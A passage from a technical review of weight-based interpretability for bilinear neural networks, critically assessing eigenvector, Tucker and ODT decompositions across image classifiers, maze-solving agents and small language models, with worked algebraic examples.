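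This is the best evidence that factoring the weights can recover a meaningful direction. But the task suits the method unusually well. Exchanging black and white reverses the sign of an image's contrast, so the square of a single projection detects both versions of the image. The rule requires one direction and no cross terms, so recovering it doesn't show whether a core with many large off-diagonal entries would be as easy to interpret.

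#### Changing the input

Pearce and colleagues used the adversarial masks described earlier to test whether eigenvectors affect the network's decisions. They built masks from the top three eigenvectors for the digit 3, using a network trained with noise, and added them to images of other digits. Accuracy fell much further than with pixel-shuffled versions of the same masks, and the network more often answered 3. The eigenvectors therefore have the effect expected from the weights.

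However, a direction's causal effect doesn't show that it has a meaning. Any direction with a large eigenvalue will change the output if it doesn't also activate competing eigenvectors, whether or not a person can name it. Shuffling the pixels is also a lenient comparison, because it destroys the smooth shapes that a digit classifier responds to.

#### Replication with a different gate

Abohwo and Mosen (2025) came closest to an independent replication in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*. They followed the procedure of Pearce and colleagues on both image datasets, but added a mild activation function to one branch of the layer to improve training. The leading eigenvectors again resembled digits and clothes, and a few dominated each spectrum. Their cosine similarity to the eigenvectors of ordinary bilinear layers, averaged over five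 runs, was at least 0.5, and at least 0.95 for the most important ones.

The agreement suggests that the original pictures weren't an artifact of one team's code. But a layer with an activation function has no exact weight tensor, so these eigenvectors describe an approximation of the layer. Abohwo and Mosen's activation function is nearly linear for small values but roughly halves an input of 2, so the approximation could be poor when the gate is strongly active. They also didn't report how accurate their networks remain when only a few eigenvectors are kept. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) takes the related approach of approximating ordinary layers with polynomials, because few developers train bilinear models.

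#### Directions in language models

The evidence from language is more anecdotal. In their one-layer TinyStories model, Pearce and colleagues examined the eigenvectors that raise or lower the score of the word "swim". They mostly found grammatical patterns that apply to any verb. When they then subtracted the average output direction of nine other verbs, such as "run" and "climb", the eigenvectors became more specific. One responds to sentences about aquatic animals, and another lowers the score when water appears in a context where nobody swims, such as rain, puddles or baths.

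The largest positive eigenvector mixes contexts where somebody loves to do something with contexts where somebody puts on clothes ("swim" is also the start of "swimsuit"). The result depends heavily on the choice of output direction. Subtracting other verbs was sensible, but it required an analyst who already knew which contrast was interesting. Automatic factoring of the output mode might return the grammatical patterns instead, because many verbs share them and they may therefore have large total weight.

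Dooms and colleagues found meaningful subspaces, rather than single directions, in their bilinear autoencoders. One unit responds positively to "for instance" and "for example" and negatively to "for" in other contexts. Another responds to words related to the United States, and when they plotted the inputs along three of its eigenvectors, words with similar meanings formed clusters. They picked these examples by hand, and the units model activations rather than a layer's computation. Still, the clusters are scattered across all three dimensions, so looking at one axis at a time would miss some of the structure.

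### Bilinear layers in maze-solving agents

In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) also tried the method on game-playing agents that learn by trial and error. They replaced the agents' ReLU layers with bilinear ones. Most of the replaced layers are convolutions, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. On four simple video games, the bilinear agents performed about as well as the ReLU agents, and occasionally better. Rigg also worked on both papers by Pearce and colleagues, so this isn't a fully independent test.

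The analysis focuses on a game in which a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. When the researchers kept only two eigenvectors for each channel in all the convolutional layers, the agent performed as well as before. This looks like strong evidence of low rank, but it follows from the algebra. A channel here is a single hidden unit with two filters, w and v, and its symmetrised matrix ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ) has at most two nonzero eigenvalues:

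½(w·v + ‖w‖‖v‖) and ½(w·v − ‖w‖‖v‖)

Two eigenvectors therefore reproduce any such channel exactly, even one with random weights.

In the last bilinear layer before the agent chooses an action, the interaction matrix for each action combines many hidden units, so it could have high rank. It does have many sizeable eigenvalues, but one is much larger than the rest. The agent still solved nearly all the mazes when only the leading eigenvector for each action was kept.

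Solving mazes may be an easy test. When Oozeer and colleagues removed the final convolutional layer, the agent still solved the mazes, although it needed more steps. A truncation can therefore discard much of a layer's computation without making the agent fail. The truncation experiment is evidence that one direction per action is enough for this behaviour, but it does not show that the other directions do nothing.

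To find meaningful directions, the team first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from a network's activations, to detect cheese at one position in a maze. The training data were 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without. They used an SVD to separate the probe's channels from its positions, then diagonalised the preceding layer's interaction matrix for the main channel direction. The eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue responds to many patterns but most strongly to the cheese. The one with the most negative eigenvalue reduces the response to the other patterns, so together they act as a cheese detector.

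As with the 1s and 4s in MNIST, the positive and negative eigenvectors in this example can only be interpreted together. The example covers only the probe's main component, which accounts for 30% of its variance, and 16 components are needed to reach 90%. Oozeer and colleagues report that interpreting the eigenvectors without data was very difficult, and that even the inputs that activated an eigenvector most strongly were often uninformative. They made progress because they started from a concept they had defined themselves.

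### Do cross terms have a meaning?

Diagonalising an interaction matrix removes its cross terms, so most of the results above can't show whether cross terms are meaningful. That evidence has to come from named input directions. One example is the pairs of verbs and punctuation marks, described earlier, that predict a quotation mark. The most detailed example is a negation circuit that Pearce and colleagues found in their 6-layer TinyStories model.

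#### The negation circuit

The circuit mentioned earlier has sparse autoencoder features as its axes. In layer 4, Pearce and colleagues picked an output feature that is active on negation words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". It raises the scores of positive words such as "good" and "safe". A companion feature raises the scores of negative words, and its decoder direction is nearly opposite to the first feature's, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

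The largest entries in the first feature's slice connect two groups of input features. One group is active on negation words, and the other makes negative words such as "bad" more likely. Pairs with one feature from each group have large positive entries, while each feature's entry with itself is negligible. This is the AND pattern from the earlier table. If the story so far makes a negative word likely and the current word is "not", the layer shifts the prediction towards a positive word. An input feature that makes positive words more likely has the opposite sign when paired with negation, as expected from this explanation.

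The slice's two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, fit the same explanation. Write p and q for the components of the input along their eigenvectors, and rotate these axes by 45 degrees, with a = (p + q)/√2 and b = (p − q)/√2. Then

0.62p² − 0.66q² = 1.28ab − 0.02a² − 0.02b²

In the new coordinates, the slice has an off-diagonal entry of 0.64 and diagonal entries of −0.02. A Tucker core with these axes would represent the circuit as almost a pure cross term. HOSVD applied to this slice alone would return p and q instead. Rotating the core to make it simpler wouldn't necessarily help either, because both versions have essentially two nonzero entries.

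This is good evidence that a large cross term in a trained language model can have a clear meaning. The typical cross term in the slice is much smaller, with a standard deviation of 0.004, so the circuit wasn't just picked from many similarly large entries. But Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked the example, and one example can't show how many large entries have a meaning. Their axes also came from activations, so the result doesn't show that factors computed from the weights would have revealed the same circuit.

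The circuit is also only part of the slice, since the two main eigenvectors predict the feature's activation only approximately. A rough calculation suggests that most of the interaction matrix's squared size may lie outside the circuit. If the input features pointed in random directions, a standard deviation of 0.004 in 512 dimensions would give the matrix a squared size of about 4.2. The two eigenvalues contribute only 0.62² + 0.66², or about 0.8. The features aren't random, so the true share could be quite different.

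Pearce and colleagues also don't report removing these interactions from the weights to check whether the model still handles negation. Such a test would show whether the circuit is responsible for the behaviour, or whether attention and other MLP layers can produce it without the circuit.

#### Interactions planted in advance

Nema and colleagues avoid the problem of cherry-picking by choosing the interactions themselves. They divided a network's input into three groups, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and trained it to compute

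y = x₁ᵀAx₂ + x₂ᵀBx₃

where A and B are fixed matrices. The two interactions share x₂, so a network could easily mix them. After training, Nema and colleagues classified each hidden unit by the input groups to which it gives large weights. In the bilinear network, every active unit combined either x₁ with x₂ or x₂ with x₃, and many other units were inactive. Most units in a comparable ReLU network used all three groups.

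They then removed the hidden units that contributed most to the first interaction. In the bilinear network, they could remove nearly all of this interaction while keeping more than 90% of the network's performance on the other. In the ReLU network, performance on both fell together. The bilinear network kept its advantage when A and B had ranks from one to four, although separating the interactions became harder as the rank rose.

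So a trained bilinear layer can keep meaningful cross terms apart, even when they share an input. This is the most controlled evidence on cross terms, but it concerns hidden units rather than a Tucker core, and HOSVD could mix what the hidden units separate. Take the smallest version of the task, y = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, where each group is a single number. With x₁, x₂ and x₃ as axes, the core has an entry of 0.5 for each of the two interactions. HOSVD removes the cross terms, as it does for any layer with a single output, and gives

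y = 0.71a² − 0.71b², with a = 0.5x₁ + 0.71x₂ + 0.5x₃ and b = 0.5x₁ − 0.71x₂ + 0.5x₃

Both directions contain all three inputs, so an analyst would need to know the input groups already to find the two interactions.

The same example exposes a gap in the team's mathematical explanation. They assume that training minimises the squared difference between the layer's interaction matrix and a target matrix, and that the two matrices already have the same singular vectors. If cᵢ is the layer's coefficient for singular vector pair i and sᵢ is the target's, they derive

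dcᵢ/dt = −(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)(cᵢ − sᵢ)

where aᵢ and bᵢ measure the size of the two weight matrices along that pair. Each coefficient changes independently of the others, so training can remove one without disturbing the rest. But these coefficients belong to the singular vectors of the whole matrix, which in the example combine x₁ with x₃. The derivation therefore doesn't explain why the hidden units separate the two planted interactions.

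The separation may not come from dropping the activation function either. In a simpler experiment with two planted products, gated layers with activation functions (SwiGLU and GeGLU) separated the products about as well as bilinear layers did, even though the gated layers have no weight tensor to factor. Nema and colleagues also caution that they chose tasks with a clear algebraic structure, and that networks trained on images or other open-ended data may not separate interactions this way.

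## Can the reading be carried through several layers?

Most of the experiments so far involve networks with one bilinear layer, or a single layer taken out of a deeper model. In a deep network, a layer's core can mislead because it contains no information about the layers above and below. Take a network whose first layer computes

h₁ = 10x₁² and h₂ = x₂²

and whose second layer computes

y = 0.001h₁² + h₂²

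An HOSVD of the first layer ranks h₁ far above h₂ because their slices have squared sizes of 100 and 1. But the second layer gives h₁ very little weight. Substituting the first layer into the second gives y = 0.1x₁⁴ + x₂⁴, so keeping only the first layer's leading output direction would discard x₂⁴, the term with the larger coefficient.

The second layer's weights are misleading too. They make h₂² look 1,000 times as important as h₁², but h₁ takes much larger values, so the ratio of the coefficients in y is only 10. Earlier layers also determine which inputs a layer can receive. In this network, for example, h₁ and h₂ are never negative. If the first layer always left a third coordinate at zero, a large core entry for that coordinate in the second layer would have no effect.

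### Higher degrees

Each bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial it receives, so two layers give degree four and L layers give degree 2ᴸ. The whole network still has a weight tensor, but with 2ᴸ input modes, one for each factor in a product of inputs. For three layers, ten outputs and 257 inputs (256 coordinates and a constant), this tensor has about 2 × 10²⁰ entries. That is too many to store, but the small tensors of the three layers determine every entry.

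Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, mix the degrees. Write B₁(x, x) for the first layer's output and B₂ for the second layer's tensor. With residual connections, the second layer receives x + B₁(x, x), and the network computes

x + B₁(x, x) + B₂(x, x) + 2B₂(x, B₁(x, x)) + B₂(B₁(x, x), B₁(x, x))

which has terms of degree one to four. Its quadratic part is the sum of the two layers' tensors. An interaction with a large entry in the first layer can therefore disappear from the network's quadratic terms if the second layer has an equal entry of opposite sign.

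Tensors also correspond less closely to functions in deeper networks. Symmetrising a single layer leaves one tensor per function. Doing the same for several layers would require averaging over every order of all the inputs, which would destroy the layered structure that makes the calculation feasible. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore symmetrise each layer separately, so different layered tensors can still represent the same function. For example, a network can compute x₁²x₂² by squaring x₁x₂ or by multiplying x₁² by x₂², and the layered tensors of these two networks have no nonzero entry in common.

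### A tree of eigenvectors

In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues extend the eigenvector method to deep networks made only of bilinear layers. They start with an output direction, such as a digit, and diagonalise its interaction matrix in the last layer. Each eigenvector is a direction in that layer's input, which is also the output of the layer below. They can therefore use it as an output direction there and diagonalise again. For two layers, this gives

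output = Σᵢ λᵢ (Σⱼ μᵢⱼ (wᵢⱼᵀx)²)²

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues in the second layer, and the μᵢⱼ and wᵢⱼ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors that the i-th branch has in the first. The result is a tree in which two input directions interact only at the layer where their branches join. It is exact and requires no data.

Pearce and colleagues carried the reading through both layers of a two-layer MNIST network. Each digit typically had one prominent positive eigenvalue and one prominent negative eigenvalue in the second layer. In the positive branch for the digit 6, first-layer eigenvectors with positive μ show sharp lines specific to a 6, while those with negative μ show vague shapes unlike a 6. The negative branch has sharp lines unlike a 6 and vague 6-like shapes. Pearce and colleagues suggest that this helps the network reject lookalikes. A digit that roughly resembles a 6 would activate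 the vague 6-like shapes, which lower the score, while a true 6 would also activate the sharp 6-specific lines strongly enough to outweigh that effect.

This explanation is plausible, but the paper presents it as a hypothesis. The second layer squares the total of each branch, so a large negative total affects the score as much as a large positive one. The vague non-6 shapes in the positive branch could therefore raise the score of a 6 if nothing cancelled them. We can't tell what a first-layer eigenvector does from the sign of its eigenvalue alone.

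The larger problem is the size of the tree, since the number of first-layer eigenvectors for each output is the network's width raised to the power of its depth. A two-layer network with 300 dimensions has 90,000 per digit, and a six-layer network with 512 dimensions has about 18 quadrillion per output. Pearce and colleagues think the full tree may be useful in toy models but probably won't scale to large ones without improvements. Pruning branches with small eigenvalues would help, but each remaining branch would still have its own directions. A shared basis for each layer, as in Tucker decomposition, needs only as many directions as the layer has dimensions.

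### Choosing each layer's basis from the whole network

In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms and colleagues find such a basis by taking the whole network into account. Their architecture, the χ-net ("Compositionally and Hierarchically Interpretable network"), has a linear embedding, a stack of bilinear layers and a linear unembedding. Each layer also receives a constant input of 1. Without it, every term would have degree exactly 2ᴸ, which would harm generalisation because real problems often depend on lower-degree terms. During training, the researchers normalise activations by an average length instead of each input's own length. This average is fixed after training, so they can fold it into the weights and the network remains a polynomial.

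Their algorithm, ODT, has three steps: orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation.

1. Orthogonalisation goes from the input to the output. It flattens each layer's tensor into its output unfolding and factors this matrix as RQ, where the rows of Q are perpendicular unit vectors and R is a small square matrix. Q replaces the layer, and R moves into both inputs of the next layer. The network still computes the same function, but the sizes of the weights have moved upwards. In the opening example, R has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, so the first layer becomes h₁ = x₁² and h₂ = x₂², and the second becomes y = 0.1h₁² + h₂².

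2. Diagonalisation goes from the output back to the input. It starts with the Gram matrix UᵀU of the unembedding U, which records how strongly each pair of hidden coordinates affects the same outputs. If Γ is the Gram matrix above a layer and Qₐ is the interaction matrix of the layer's output coordinate a, the Gram matrix below the layer is

 Γ′ = Σ Γ(a, b) QₐQ_b

 where the sum runs over a and b. The eigenvectors of each Gram matrix become the new axes at that point in the network. Each eigenvalue is the part of the whole network tensor's squared size that lies along the corresponding axis.

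3. Truncation keeps the leading eigenvectors at each point and folds them into the layers on either side.

If Γ is the identity, Γ′ equals M, the input-mode Gram matrix of HOSVD. So the diagonalisation step is like HOSVD, except that it weights the layer's outputs by their effect on the rest of the network. In the example, Γ′ has 0.01 and 1 on its diagonal, so h₂ ranks above h₁ by a factor of 100, the square of the ratio between the coefficients in y.

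Dooms and colleagues also bound the truncation error in the weights, but leave a bound on the loss for future work. In a three-layer network, the unfolded tree contains 15 copies of the connections between layers. Discarding at most 1/15 of 1%, or about 0.07%, of the squared singular values at each connection keeps the relative error of the whole tensor below 10%.

For layers of width h, the algorithm takes time proportional to h⁴ per layer and memory proportional to h³, and memory is the main constraint for wide networks. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid storing a layer's full tensor in a related recursion, which they use to compute tensor similarity. It goes upwards from the input and starts with Γ equal to the identity. When a network is compared with itself, each step computes, up to a constant factor,

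K = ½[(WΓWᵀ) ⊙ (VΓVᵀ) + (WΓVᵀ) ⊙ (VΓWᵀ)]

and uses PKPᵀ as the next Γ. This is the earlier formula for the output-mode Gram matrix, but with Γ included to account for the layers below. Similar formulas could probably reduce the memory that ODT needs.

### The house-number network

Dooms and colleagues tested ODT on a three-layer χ-net with 256 hidden dimensions, trained on greyscale house-number images with added noise. The network reached about 85% accuracy. They could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop. The loss dipped after they removed about 90%. They aren't certain why, but suggest that removing only some of the network's spurious correlations may destabilise it, while removing all of them helps.

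They also compared ODT with an SVD of each layer alone. The table gives the effective number of dimensions at each connection, a measure that gives less weight to directions with small singular values.

| Connection | SVD of each layer alone | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Layer 3 to unembedding | 229.2 | 5.7 |

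The differences are large, but not all of them are evidence of learned structure. The network has ten outputs, so at most ten directions can matter at the last connection, whatever the weights are. An SVD of layer 3 can't detect this limit because it ignores the unembedding. The constant input also accounts for much of the low dimension elsewhere. When Dooms and colleagues left it out, they got about 14 effective dimensions.

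In the first two layers, interactions with the constant make up about 90% of the size of the interaction matrices. A product with a constant is linear, so these layers mostly add up patterns from the embedding, such as edges and rough digit shapes. The third layer is denser and combines many of these patterns. Because the lower layers are nearly linear, the researchers could trace the third layer's eigenvectors back to pixels. The leading eigenvector for each digit looked like a typical example of that digit.

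They also used these eigenvectors to explain individual predictions. For one image of a 3 that resembles a 9, the feature with the largest positive contribution belongs to the digit 9. Many small negative contributions lower the score of 9, so 3 scores slightly higher. An explanation based only on the largest features would have given the wrong answer.

This is good evidence that a basis chosen from the whole network can reveal structure that separate decompositions miss. It is weaker evidence that we can interpret interactions across several layers, because this network has few such interactions. Most of its nonlinearity is in the last layer, and a one-layer χ-net is only 1.6 percentage points less accurate. Some nonlinearity is needed, since a linear model reaches only 23% accuracy. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models with complex interactions between layers to be harder to interpret.

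### Are the axes still arbitrary?

ODT removes the arbitrary choice of basis between layers. We can multiply the hidden coordinates by an invertible matrix T and undo this in the next layer, but doing so can change each layer's HOSVD. In the opening example, measuring h₁ in units 100 times larger would make it look less important than h₂ in the first layer. ODT gives the same hidden axes with either unit, up to sign, because orthogonalisation removes the units before diagonalisation ranks the directions.

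ODT's axes are still a convention. For a single layer without an embedding, ODT gives the same input axes as HOSVD, with the same problems of ties, units and mixed features. In a deep network, its ranking of the axes reflects the whole network instead of one layer, but ODT still doesn't identify features.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues note that residual connections also remove the freedom to choose T, because they carry the input's coordinates through every layer. This makes the coordinates comparable between layers but doesn't give them a meaning. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) gives a related result for deep networks whose hidden units apply a polynomial of fixed degree. The function of such a network determines its weights, up to trivial changes, exactly when the same is true for every pair of successive layers. As with CP, this uniqueness only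 identifies the hidden units.

### Attention

Standard attention compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at others, then applies softmax, which exponentiates the resulting scores and divides them by their sum. Softmax isn't a polynomial, so the whole model has no exact weight tensor even if every MLP layer is bilinear. *TensorLens* (2026) keeps softmax and writes the transformer as a tensor that depends on the input, but an analyst has to run the model on a text to get that tensor.

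Bilinear attention replaces softmax with the product of two attention patterns. Each pattern multiplies a query by a key, both linear in the activations, so it has degree two. The product of the two patterns has degree four, and multiplying by the values, which are also linear, gives degree five. Stacking two such layers gives degree 25. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used this design in a two-layer language model without MLP layers.

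The drop in performance seems modest. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Logan Riggs trained language models with 500 million parameters and found that the version with bilinear layers and without softmax needed about 4% more batches of data to reach the same loss. Given several caveats, his estimate ranges from 15% worse to 10% better. These results make exact analysis of whole transformers possible in principle, but the published ODT experiment covers only an image classifier without attention.

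### Faithfulness and description length

A deep network can be decomposed in several ways, so we need a standard for choosing between them. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose choosing the shortest explanation that is faithful enough. They require each part of the explanation to be faithful as well as the whole, so someone should be able to reconstruct every component from its explanation to within a set error. An explanation that only predicts the network's outputs doesn't qualify, because a different mechanism could produce the same outputs.

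Description length, measured in bits, can be divided into two parts. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to describe the components and how they connect. Interpretation complexity is the number needed to relate those components to human concepts, which depends on the person. By this measure, a new decomposition is better only if it saves at least as many bits in representation as it adds in interpretation.

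The worked example is a small linear classifier for animals and colours, counting 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each component or connection. As a single matrix, the classifier takes 2,096 bits. Splitting it into parts that share an intermediate result reduces this to 1,824 bits, and removing an unnecessary connection between the animal and colour parts reduces it to 1,744.

By the same count, at 8 bits per number, a bilinear layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units takes about 25 million bits. If 100 directions per mode give an acceptable error, a Tucker decomposition takes about 5 million. In the full eigenvector tree for one digit in the two-layer MNIST network, the first-layer eigenvectors alone contain 27 million numbers, at least 50 times the number of weights in both bilinear layers combined. The tree is faithful and has simple interactions, but it's far too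 long to be a concise explanation.

Gauderis and colleagues also distinguish methods that approximate each component separately from methods that approximate only the network as a whole. Separate approximation ties every claim to a known component but misses structure that spans layers, as the SVD did in the house-number network. Global approximation can find this structure, but its parts may no longer correspond to the original components. Truncated ODT falls between the two because it chooses directions globally but keeps the network's layers.

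The framework doesn't yet settle whether a Tucker core is interpretable. Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression improves an explanation if the code gives shorter descriptions to models that people find easier to interpret, but someone still has to design such a code. Counting parameters isn't enough, because rotating a dense core changes its meaning but not its number of parameters. A code that gives sparse cores shorter descriptions would distinguish between some rotations, but using it would again require assuming that features interact sparsely.
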